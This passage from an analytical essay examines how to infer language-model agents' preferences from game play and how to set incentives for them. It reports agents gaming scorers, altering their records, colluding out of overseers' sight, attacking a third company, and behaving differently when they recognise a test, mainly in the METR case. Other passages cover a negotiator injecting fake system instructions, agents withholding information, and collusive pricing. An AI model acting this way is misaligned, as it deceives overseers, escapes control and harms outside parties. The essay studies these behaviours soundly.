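Changing the stakes helps to separate preferences from different kinds of error. Changing only the payoff from exploitation distinguishes a weak preference with consistent choices from a strong one with noisy choices, as in the earlier comparison of payoffs of 5 and 9. Multiplying every payoff by the same number helps to distinguish errors that become rarer as the stakes rise from lapses, which do not. If all the payoffs double, a selfish agent with a precision of 1 cooperates with a cooperator only 2 percent of the time instead of 12, because the mistake costs twice as much. An agent with a lapse rate of 10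 percent would still cooperate at least 5 percent of the time, however large the payoffs. This test assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same as the sums grow, but some language models changed their offers in ultimatum games when the sums grew.

The tester can also add payments to an existing game. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies an outsider who can't see what the players want but can pay them according to their moves and send them signals. It gives the outsider a procedure for learning the players' utility functions. The players don't have to be in equilibrium, as long as they, like the consistent agents described earlier, do about as well over time as the best fixed action would have done. In the oak game with a cooperative partner, a selfish agent becomes indifferent when cooperation earns its firm a bonus of 2. An agent with β = 0.2 needs only 1.25, so the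 tester can use the bonus at which an agent starts to cooperate to detect a preference that was too weak to change its moves before.

Firm B can't set up such tests for A's agent, but it can use changes that happen anyway. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that identifying the reward requires observing behaviour in at least two sufficiently different environments. Observing one agent in a changing environment can serve the same purpose if the agent adapts to the changes and keeps the same reward. B's managers may therefore learn more about A's agent from a drought, a jump in prices or the announced end of a contract than from many ordinary seasons. They should check that A hasn't changed the model or its instructions in the meantime.

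### Evidence from inside the model

When two motives lead to the same moves, a deployer with access to the model's internal activity can also look there for evidence of the motive. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, that determine what it writes next. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools for reading and changing them. A probe learns from labelled examples to detect one chosen concept in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without being told what to look for, to break the activations down into many features, ideally ones that people can recognise. Researchers can also use either tool to steer the model, which means artificially strengthening a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes.

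Fan and colleagues used probes and sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.3 70B in four tasks, two of which concerned preferences. Steering generally changed the model's behaviour more effectively than a simple persona prompt did, but its advantage was smaller over prompts that included examples or asked the model to reason step by step. Probes were better at moving behaviour in a direction chosen in advance, and sparse autoencoders were better at finding traits the researchers hadn't thought of.

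The test of altruism shows how hard it is to match a feature to a motive. In an ultimatum game, the model accepted or rejected offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. An altruistic responder accepts a low offer because the proposer benefits, but a selfish one also accepts it because a few tokens are better than none. Acceptance alone therefore can't show that steering made the model more altruistic, since steering might have made it more selfish or less averse to getting less than the proposer. A better check would be a dictator game, or an order to help a partner known to defect that leaves the model worse off.

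Firm A could use these tools on the repeated oak game, where selfish and fair agents behave almost identically. It would train one probe for concern about B's supply and another for expected retaliation, using situations in which the two motives lead to different moves. Then it would weaken each concept in turn while the agent played the repeated game. If weakening expected retaliation stopped the agent from cooperating, but weakening concern about B's supply did not, the agent was probably cooperating for strategic reasons.

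The evidence would be suggestive at best. A probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it to decide. An agent planning to exploit a shortage would also have to represent B's supply, so a feature that tracks B's interests need not reflect any concern for them. Steering shows that a feature can change behaviour, though a strong intervention may also disturb the model in other ways. Firm A would have to confirm that each probe works in games it wasn't trained on, as it would for weights estimated from moves. Firm B could do none of this without access to the internals of A's agent, and Firm A might also lack that access if it rents the model from a vendor.

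## How language-model agents have treated one another

Before Firm A tests its own agent, it can look at what other agents built on language models have done. Researchers have watched such agents play repeated games, share a fishery, negotiate contracts and trade second-hand goods. What the agents did is easier to establish than why they did it, because a preference, a lack of skill and an instruction can all lead to the same move. The cause matters to A because it can rewrite an instruction, and a newer model may have more skill, but a preference could still affect how the agent acts in the forest.

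### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran 1,224 ten-round games between language models. GPT-4, the strongest of these models, is now old, but its behaviour shows how hard it is to infer a preference from a series of moves.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other earned nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and kept cooperating for all ten when its partner always cooperated. When its partner defected in the first round and then cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in all nine and finished with 90 points to the partner's 10.

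Inequity aversion would not produce GPT-4's 90-to-10 win. A single retaliation would have evened the score at 10 each, and eight rounds of mutual cooperation would then have brought both players to 74. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent whose aversion to being ahead (β) is above 0.2 prefers 74 each to winning 90 to 10. Mistrust doesn't explain the result either. When told in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 still defected in every round.

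Yet GPT-4 wasn't consistently selfish. It kept cooperating with the partner that always cooperated, whereas a selfish player would have defected at least in the last round. GPT-4 probably wasn't cooperating for future gains, because its behaviour didn't change in last rounds or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. It seems to have followed a rule of cooperating until the other player defected. But after reading one sentence saying that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again with partners that had defected once.

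In a second game, both players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option pays 10 to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other does the reverse. People often take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that paid it more, even with a partner that alternated, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns. It could predict the alternation correctly from the fifth round, but it did not act on the prediction. When Akata and colleagues prompted it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it started to take turns, which suggests that its apparent stubbornness was a failure of skill. In games with 195 people, the same prompt led to more successful coordination and slightly more joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

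Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models from seven developers. The main prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the oak case, and the models know it lasts ten rounds. The table gives the cooperation rates of three models.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
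|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

The last round is the most informative about an agent's motives, because nothing it does there can be rewarded later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth and last. A selfish agent that wants a good reputation would do this, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues. A fair agent might too, if it expected its partner to defect at the end. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, or may just not reason backward from the last round.

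The overall cooperation rates are hard to compare because the models had different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, with one game in each condition, while GPT-5 Nano and 15 other models also played against one another. An agent that copies its partner will cooperate about as often as its partners do. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 71 percent of the time if its partners had cooperated in three quarters of the preceding rounds, but 40 percent if they had cooperated in two fifths. Two small Claude models that also played against other models had overall rates of 39 and 40 percent. Affonso takes the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.6 as a sign that cooperation increases with capability, but a difference in partners could account for all of it. Partners are less likely to explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it hardly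 ever cooperated even when its partner had just done so.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated after 14 percent of its partners' cooperative moves and 22 percent of their defections. According to Affonso, this matches no known strategy. However, a selfish agent with low choice precision would show the same pattern if it expected its partner to repeat its last move, because cooperating by mistake costs it less against a defector. (The study's numbers also need some caution, because its two designs add up to about 57,900 games and the reported total is 51,906.)

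*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. This is evidence against strong altruism but only weak evidence against fairness, because fair agents also defect when they doubt their partners will cooperate.

Other studies have found that reasoning does affect cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less, and groups with more of them earned less in repeated play. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes reasoning models as free riders in public goods games. Doubt about the other players could explain the lower cooperation, but the reasoning models in the six games also did less to enforce norms. An agent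 that strongly disliked being behind would still have punished free riders, even if that reduced its own earnings, so the two results together suggest self-interest. But reasoning may only have made the models better at finding the moves that earned them the most, without changing what they preferred.

### Shared resources and joint work

Kumar and colleagues studied how agents use a common resource in a simulated fishery, a type of test that dates from 2024. In one run, a single agent trained on exploitative documents caught 30 tons in the first month, while the four unmodified agents caught 10 each. The trained agent had planned its excuses in its reasoning before the catch. Kumar and colleagues had given every version of the model the same short training in tool use, so poor tool use is unlikely to explain the difference.

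A fishery's collapse is weaker evidence of greed when nobody knows how the agents would have managed otherwise. Groups of unmodified OLMo agents used up the stock in half of their runs, although no member had had exploitative training. They may have overfished because they valued their own catch above everyone else's, or because they misjudged how fast the fish would recover. B's managers would have the same difficulty telling these causes apart if the forest began to thin.

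*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a test that can distinguish acting from a motive from acting out of habit. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a probability p that all six lose everything they have kept. If each agent contributes 20 units over the ten rounds, the pool reaches exactly 120.

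Suppose that the other five do this. An agent that also contributes 20 keeps 20 for certain, and one that contributes nothing keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. A selfish agent should therefore contribute only if p is at least 0.5. An agent that wants the largest total for the group should contribute if

120 ≥ 140(1 − p), that is, if p is at least about 0.14

At p = 0.1, neither agent has reason to contribute. If an agent gives its 20 units at every level of risk, it is probably following a default rather than weighing anyone's payoff. The paper's title suggests that this is roughly what the language models did. A deployer who saw such an agent only at high risk would credit it with good judgement or public spirit, and might be surprised when it kept contributing at risks too low to justify it.

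Agents can also fail to help when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight language models on a shared task where passing on information carried no penalty, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent.

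To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the agents' communication. If an agent still does badly when its partners automatically share everything it needs, it lacks the skill to use the information. If it does well then, but its group does badly when it has to do the sharing, the problem is its willingness to share. Several capable models actively withheld information that was of no use to them alone. Clear procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information.

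An agent with even a tiny altruism weight would share information when it lost nothing by doing so. An agent that disliked being behind might refuse if its help would put someone else ahead. A selfish agent would be indifferent, so a habit of guarding information could be enough to make it refuse. The study shows that some models failed to carry out a cooperative instruction they were able to follow, but it does not show which of these motives, if any, caused the failure.

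### Negotiation

In a negotiation, the agents can talk, and either side can leave. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) reports on a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in over 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts with many issues. According to the researchers' announcement in GlobeNewswire (2026), agents designed to be warm and kind consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

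One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, not fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it completed few deals and struggled to gain much. For example, an agent that earns 9 units per deal but closes one in four earns less overall than an agent that earns 5 and closes three in four.

The other agents may have walked away for reasons other than a dislike of unfairness. A selfish agent also walks away when an offer doesn't meet a limit set by its instructions. The competition's winner, for example, had instructions to work out such a limit before every negotiation.

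An agent could be warm without caring about the other side. One agent, "Therapist 2.0", had orders to build rapport above all else and to use what it learned by listening to extract as much value as it could. It reached deals, did well for itself and left the other agents with a good impression. If B's agent writes friendly messages, A learns mostly about the instructions B's staff gave that agent.

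Some agents lost value because they were gullible. A high-scoring entry sent messages that looked like system instructions, asking its counterpart to list its offers down to the final one and promising not to see the answers. An agent that complied revealed its bargaining position, and an observer who saw only the resulting price might have thought the agent was generous.

The competition doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because entrants chose their own designs. Entrants who thought of building rapport may also have prepared their agents better in other ways. Success also depended on who else took part. Ruthless agents fail when others walk away, but they might have succeeded against agents that had no alternative or were instructed to close every deal.

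Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to ordinary commerce. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and a Claude agent interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded in an online market without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

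Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four versions, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants did not know this.

Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in markets where the median price was $12. They also completed about two more deals per person. A broken bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same people as buyer and seller both times.

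Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three.

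Opus and Haiku may both have cared only about their own side, with Opus negotiating better, so the prices do not establish that Opus cared less about the other party than Haiku did. For another item, a laboratory-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and let several interested buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35.

Greater generosity in Haiku could also explain the price gap, which Anthropic attributes to the quality of the model. Generous agents and poor negotiators both sell for less and buy for more, so comparing an agent's results in the two roles can't distinguish generosity from poor negotiation. Having the models choose from menus of payoffs could help distinguish them, because dividing money between two parties requires no bargaining skill. If Haiku and Opus made the same choices, greater generosity would be a less likely explanation for Haiku's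 prices.

An even price can mislead in the same way. If A's and B's agents are equally skilled, they may settle near the middle even if neither puts any weight on the other firm's payoff.

Instructions mattered less in this market than in the competition. Participants who asked for hard bargaining did not sell significantly more often, and their sale prices were not significantly higher once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. They did not pay less as buyers either. The competition's entrants designed entire agents around a negotiating style, while these participants added a few requests in an interview of under ten minutes. The market also wasn't especially competitive, and the experiment was small and used volunteers from one company, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

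### Cooperation against the deployer

So far, more cooperation between the agents has meant better results for their deployers. If A and B sold tables in the same town, their agents could also cooperate by keeping prices high. With the payoffs of the oak case, each firm would earn 3 with high prices and 1 with low ones, and the gain would come at their customers' expense. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), from the research group Centre for Human Progress, identifies this as a risk even when every agent serves its own user faithfully. The firms might not want this either, if they had never agreed to fix prices but could be penalized for it.

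The threat of retaliation can sustain high prices even if the agents don't care about each other, just as it sustains moderate orders in the repeated oak game. As Affonso notes, Calvano and colleagues had already shown that simpler learning algorithms settle on collusive prices without being told to. The effect of prompts in Lu and colleagues' pricing game suggests that instructions could also lead language models to set high prices. A regulator who found high prices would therefore have to check how the agents responded to a price cut, and what their deployers had told them, before concluding anything about their motives.

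Agents can also work together to defeat their deployer's purpose in running them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to examine it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tests of hacking skill, some of which were accidentally impossible. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They mostly used these messages to look for ways to deceive the scoring system, and about 700 of them went on to attack another company, Hugging Face, in search of clues about that system.

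Some agents ran experiments so that the group would learn something, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances of completing their task. Altruism would explain this, but METR's account contains several other explanations.

Many of these agents had little to lose. Some had been given impossible tasks or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Others had almost used up their run's computing budget, and agents acting as recruiters looked for them for that reason. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2 percent chance of success, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected successes of its own, or nothing if it had no chance, for 2 expected successes elsewhere. If it values the sum of the others' successes, an altruism weight of 0.01 is enough to justify the choice.

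Some experiments were also gambles that could have helped the agent itself, since success would have made an impossible task possible. A general method of deceiving the scorer would have helped every agent, so contributing to the search was partly in each agent's own interest, as in the collective-risk game.

Recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin suggests that models trained to be agreeable may give in to repeated requests. He also suggests that the models may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human texts, or that developers may have trained them in groups with a shared reward. Either of these last two explanations could produce a real social preference, while giving in to pressure would produce one only toward agents that insist.

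METR reports that the agents had a general inclination to help their peers. To measure how strong it was, researchers would have to offer the same choice to an agent that had a good chance of completing its own task, was under no pressure, and had nothing to gain from helping.

Over 90 percent of 533 agents that were already on the message board joined the attack. But METR examined only agents that had used the board, a small share of those that OpenAI had started. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, quotes its reasoning, where it called another agent's actions malicious. The investigators had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

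Why agents cooperate may matter less to a deployer than what they cooperate to do. Suppose deployers A and B judge their agents by delivery records the agents keep. The agents could agree to confirm each other's false entries, and both would look successful while the forest was depleted. Even agents with no regard for each other could keep this up as long as each needed the other's confirmation.

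### From tests to use

This evidence helps predict how A's agent will behave only if an agent's conduct in one setting predicts its conduct in another. Models' answers to questions about their values are a poor predictor of their conduct. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared several ways of asking models about their values and found that the answers correlated only weakly with the actions the models preferred. The answers also varied with changes in wording and format that didn't affect the meaning.

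Interactive tests may do better, but their results can depend on the kind of cooperation involved. In *CoopValue*, Tang and Yeh (2026) gave 24 models 1,778 scenarios in which two values conflict, such as security and independence. The scenarios cover reciprocal cooperation, cooperation between competitors and altruistic help, to show how a model's priorities vary between them. Firm A would learn most from the scenarios about competitors, since A and B compete for the oak they have to preserve. The language of the game can also affect cooperation. In one condition in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

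A more serious problem is that an agent may recognise a test. The agents in METR's investigation knew they were being tested. They had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they believed a scorer would check their records to see how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents put much of their effort into deceiving a scorer that did not exist. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering their records. They would presumably have behaved differently if they had expected nobody to examine them.

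Suppose that half of purchasing agents are fair and always cooperate in A's test, while the other half cooperate only if they recognise it as a test, which they do 90 percent of the time. When A's agent cooperates, the probability that it is fair rises from 50 to only 53 percent. Repeating the test won't help much if an agent that recognises it once will recognise it again. If the second group recognised the test only 20 percent of the time, the probability would rise to 83 percent, so A would learn more by making the test resemble ordinary work than by making it longer.

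The agent itself may also change between the test and its use. Among the small OpenAI models that Affonso tested, the cooperation rate was 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini, 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models went the other way, from 8.3 percent for version 2.0 to 28.5 percent for 2.5 and 56.8 percent for 3. These comparisons are sounder than those with the frontier models, because all six models played in the same design. (The paper warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often. On its own figures, defection slightly less than doubles, from 49.7 to 93.7 percent.)

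Even if the agent stays the same, its partners may not. Take an agent with the rates of Claude Opus 4.6, and assume that it responds only to its partner's last move. Its probability of cooperating in any season after the first is

0.045 + 0.883 × (probability that its partner cooperated last season)

The agent cooperates 93 percent of the time with a partner that always cooperates, but only about 5 percent of the time after the first season with a partner like GPT-5 Nano. If it meets a copy of itself and both start by cooperating, the rate falls to 59 percent by the tenth season and approaches 38 percent, because each stray defection sets off retaliation and the agents rarely forgive. The underlying rates pool different rounds and games, so real agents may differ from these figures. But a firm that had tested its agent only with a partner that always cooperates would expect 93 percent in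 all three cases.

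## Setting incentives when preferences are unknown

Even if Firm A can't find out how B's agent weighs payoffs, it may be able to get the payoffs changed. Suppose an inspector in the oak forest sees every order, and the defecting firm pays a fine f for each defection, which goes to neither firm. Suppose also that the agents compare payoffs after fines.

### A fine for over-ordering

If B's agent cooperates, A's agent gets 3 by cooperating or 5 − f by defecting, and its defection leaves B's agent with 0. A selfish agent cooperates if f is at least 2. An agent with β = 0.2 also dislikes being ahead, so it values defection at 0.8 × (5 − f) and cooperates if f is at least 1.25.

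If B's agent defects, B pays the fine too. A's agent then leaves both firms with 1 − f by defecting, or leaves A with 0 and B with 5 − f by cooperating. A selfish agent cooperates if f is at least 1, but an agent that dislikes being behind cooperates only if

f ≥ (1 + 5α) / (1 + α)

which is about 2.78 for α = 0.8 and 3.67 for α = 2. The table shows the smallest fine that makes each kind of agent cooperate.

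| Agent | If its partner cooperates | If its partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 1 |
| Mildly altruistic (λ = 0.25) | 1 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | 1.25 | 2.78 |
| Fair (α = 0.8, β = 0.6) | 0 | 2.78 |
| Spiteful (α = 0.3, β = −0.3) | 2.69 | 1.92 |

A fine of 2.1 makes selfish agents cooperate whatever each expects the other to do. The same fine can fail with two agents whose α is 0.8. If each expects the other to defect, defecting is worth 1 − 2.1 = −1.1 and cooperating is worth −0.8 × 2.9 = −2.32, so both defect and both firms pay the fine. Each firm then loses 1.1 a season, whereas it would have earned 1 without the fine.

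A fine of 5 works for every agent in the table, because it takes away everything a lone defector earns and leaves no gap between the firms' earnings. If nobody made mistakes, nobody would pay it, and there would be no reason to find out the agents' types. But suppose the inspector mistakes one moderate order in 20 for a defection. A fine of 2 then costs each firm about 0.1 a season, and a fine of 5 about 0.25. Knowing that both agents are selfish is therefore worth about 0.15 a season to each firm. It is worth more if a firm that earned 1 in a season can't afford a fine of 5.

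The inspector has to know who placed each order and how large it was. A firm could avoid the fine by placing part of its order through another company. An envious agent would also have a reason to accuse its rival falsely, since the fine lowers the rival's payoff.

### Who receives the money and who pays it

A smaller sum is enough if it goes to the injured firm. If a lone defector pays its partner 2.5, both end the season with 2.5. Each firm then gets less from exploiting a cooperator than from mutual cooperation (2.5 instead of 3), and more from cooperating with a defector than from mutual defection (2.5 instead of 1). The firms' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so α, β and λ make no difference, and every agent in the table cooperates. Pooling the firms' profits and dividing them equally has the same result. However, compensation gives B an incentive to make a false accusation, because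 it would collect 2.5, and under profit sharing each firm keeps an extra 0.5 for every unit of profit it hides.

A third-party sponsor could instead pay a bonus for each moderate order. The minimum bonuses equal the minimum fines in the table, but the sponsor must pay them every season. Two selfish agents need 2 each, so the sponsor pays 4, which is as much as cooperation adds to the firms' joint earnings (from 2 to 6). If the sponsor knew that both agents had β = 0.2 and expected each other to cooperate, it could pay 1.25 each and save 1.5 a season.

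Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planning agent that learns to set rewards and punishments. Two simple learners played a social dilemma 4,000 times, and after each round the planner could give each learner up to 3 points or take up to 3 away. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for the planner because a reward or punishment affects only what the learners do later, not the result of the current round. The planner therefore calculates how each possible reward or punishment would shift the learners' next updates, and chooses the ones that would raise their total payoff after those updates.

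The planner began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which requires less intervention once defection is rare. If a learner cooperates 90 percent of the time, a bonus of 2 for cooperating averages 1.8 per round, while a penalty of 2 for defecting averages 0.2. Total intervention approached zero as the learners came to cooperate almost always.

When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off, cooperation lasted in some games but not in others, which the payoffs may explain. A player that abandons mutual cooperation gets 2 instead of 3 in their stag hunt, but 4 instead of 3 in their prisoner's dilemma. The oak case resembles the stag hunt if both agents are fair and the prisoner's dilemma if they are selfish, so a sponsor that doesn't know their types can't tell whether cooperation would last if it stopped paying.

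The planner can estimate the learners' policies from their moves, without seeing their internal parameters. But it assumes that each learner changes its policy only to increase its own reward. An envious learner would also react to what the planner gives its partner.

### Paying for results

A sponsor may see the state of the forest but not the orders. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies payments that depend on outcomes when the payer can't see the actions behind them. The payer can offer money but can't impose a fine, a restriction economists call limited liability.

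In one step of their introductory example, the agent chooses between a costly action and a free one. The costly action takes 0.8 of effort and produces a good outcome 90 percent of the time. The free action produces it 10 percent of the time. The good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the payer. If the payer offers b for a good outcome, a selfish agent makes the effort if

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, that is, if b ≥ 1

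The payer then keeps 0.9 × (1.56 − 1) = 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.16 if it offers nothing. If it could see the action, it could pay 0.8 directly for the effort and keep 0.6, so not seeing the action costs it 0.1. A payer that doesn't know the agent's preferences may also overpay, because an agent that put an altruism weight of 0.2 on the payer's result would make the effort for about 0.81 per good outcome.

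When a game lasts many steps, the best payment also depends on what the agent expects to receive later. Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best policy given the payments and finding the best payments given that policy. In a game of T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium within T + 1 rounds of calculation, where neither side could do better by changing its plan at any point in the game. For larger problems, they replace the exact calculation with neural networks.

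They also applied the method to a variant of Coins, the two-agent game described earlier, in which each coin is worth five times as much to the agent of the matching colour. An outside sponsor tried to raise the agents' total reward while spending as little as possible. The agents came close to an equilibrium, and the learned payments produced much more total reward than a simpler, hand-written scheme with the same budget.

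During training, the sponsor had access to the agents' own estimates of how much reward each action would bring. The researchers then tested its payments on agents whose estimates it couldn't see. They also suggest small extra payments, which they call nudging, for when an agent departs slightly from the predicted behaviour. An agent with a large α could depart by much more than a nudge would cover.

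### Learning what to pay

A payer that can't observe an agent's preferences can vary the agent's bonus, as in the earlier test, to find out how large it must be for the agent to cooperate. The payer doesn't need to know whether the agent dislikes being ahead or has little use for more oak, as long as the circumstances stay the same.

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, deal with an agent that is still discovering its own rewards. In each round, the payer (the principal) offers a payment for each possible action and sees which one the agent takes, but never sees what the agent earns from it. If the agent always chose what was best for it, every choice would give the payer a reliable inequality:

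value of chosen action + its payment ≥ value of any other action + its payment

An agent that is still learning sometimes makes choices that violate this condition. The estimator therefore selects the values that require the smallest corrections to the inequalities. It needs only the history of offers and choices and doesn't assume any particular learning method.

The researchers measure success by the principal's regret, which is how much less it earns in total than a principal that knows all the average rewards from the start. They prove that this regret is sublinear, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. The proof requires a limit on how often the agent fails to choose its best option. They show that this condition is met by a simple learner that usually takes the option that has done best so far and sometimes tries another at random.

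The agent in this model pursues its own reward but doesn't try to influence what the principal learns. Dogan and colleagues note that it doesn't know the principal's model and doesn't try to learn it. In the forest example, a more strategic agent could refuse several bonuses it would gladly have accepted, so that the sponsor offers more later.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) allows for this kind of manipulation. In each round, the agent privately learns something that affects both sides' rewards, such as how urgently its firm needs oak that season. It reports this to the principal, perhaps falsely, and then takes an action the principal can't see. The principal knows neither side's reward function and observes only the reports and its own results.

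To discourage false reports, the principal waits before acting on them. Suppose a lie would gain the agent 10 once the principal acts on it. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and the principal waits 50 rounds, that gain is worth only about 0.05 at the time of the lie, so even a small immediate loss from lying makes honesty the better choice. The principal then narrows down the agent's possible reward functions with a procedure like binary search. It divides them into sectors, offers choices that would lead agents in different sectors to report differently, and keeps the most likely sector.

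With this method, the principal's regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. If regret were 10 after 100 rounds, it would be about 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per round would fall from 0.1 to about 0.01.

The delay works only if the agent discounts the future enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same lie would still be worth about 6 after a delay of 50 rounds. Wu and colleagues don't require the principal to know the discount factor, but the delay must be longer for a more patient agent. In the forest, selfish agents cooperate over repeated seasons only if they are patient, but patience also makes it more profitable to mislead a sponsor.

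Unlike the previous two models, the one in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) covers an environment that changes as agents act, such as a forest that thins as they cut it. The agent's actions affect its own reward, the principal's reward and the situation both will face next, and both sides learn as they go. The principal first estimates which payments would make the agent take each action, then uses these payments to steer the agent toward the highest total reward over the long run. The average shortfall in total reward tends to zero if the agent explores enough and does reasonably well by its own standards.

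Conditions like these are hard to avoid. Helou cites earlier work showing that if nothing restricts how an agent may respond to payments, the principal's average loss per round might not shrink.

All three guarantees concern one principal and one agent, but the oak market has two agents that respond to each other. The agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 needs a bonus of 1.25 if its partner cooperates and 2.78 if its partner defects. If a sponsor learned the lower number while B's agent was cooperating, its payments would become too small as soon as B's agent defected, even though the preferences of A's agent had not changed.

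### Agents that refuse unfair offers

An agent can also create incentives for others through its own behaviour. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents that make fair offers with AI agents that accept only fair offers. In its simulated ultimatum games, 100 people always propose and 100 others always respond. Proposers offer either half of the sum or 10 percent. Strict responders accept only half, while lenient ones accept either offer. The people tend to imitate whoever in their group earns more, including AI agents, which never change their own behaviour.

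Strict AI responders were much more effective than generous AI proposers. When people copied successful players only loosely, a single strict responder was enough for fair offers and strict responses to prevail among people. A single generous proposer led human proposers to make fair offers, but only some human responders became strict. When people copied successful players very closely, generous proposers had no effect.

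The difference comes from the payoffs. A fair offer always earns the proposer 0.5. A low offer earns 0.9 if accepted and nothing otherwise, so it is the worse choice when more than four in nine responders are strict. Each strict AI agent therefore makes low offers less profitable. A generous AI proposer doesn't affect what other proposers earn, and it gives responders no reason to be strict because it treats strict and lenient responders alike.

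Song and colleagues report that about 58 strict AI responders were enough when people copied success most closely, but this number should be treated with some caution. If all 100 human responders are lenient, the model's own payoffs make a low offer worse than a fair one only when there are more than 80 strict agents. With 58, the low offer still earns 0.9 × 100/158, or about 0.57.

In a further version, AI proposers predicted what each responder would accept, offering half to strict responders and 10 percent to lenient ones. If all the human proposers make low offers, strict responders therefore earn more than lenient ones once there are more than 25 such AI proposers. Sustaining fairness generally took fewer of these agents than of the other two kinds.

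The AI proposers in this version know exactly what each responder will accept. Real agents would have to rely on past behaviour or reputation scores, and every lenient responder would gain by appearing strict. The simulation also contains no language models. Its people are motivated only to copy success, so they don't refuse low offers out of resentment, as many real people do.

It also leaves open who would deploy the strict agents. A firm whose agent refuses a 10 percent offer loses that 10 percent, while every responder benefits if proposers become more generous. Deploying a strict agent can therefore be a social dilemma. A firm would have a private reason to deploy one if proposers could see that the agent was strict, since they would then offer it more. Otherwise, a marketplace or a public body might have to supply the strict agents and accept the lost deals.

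### Acting on the choice of agent

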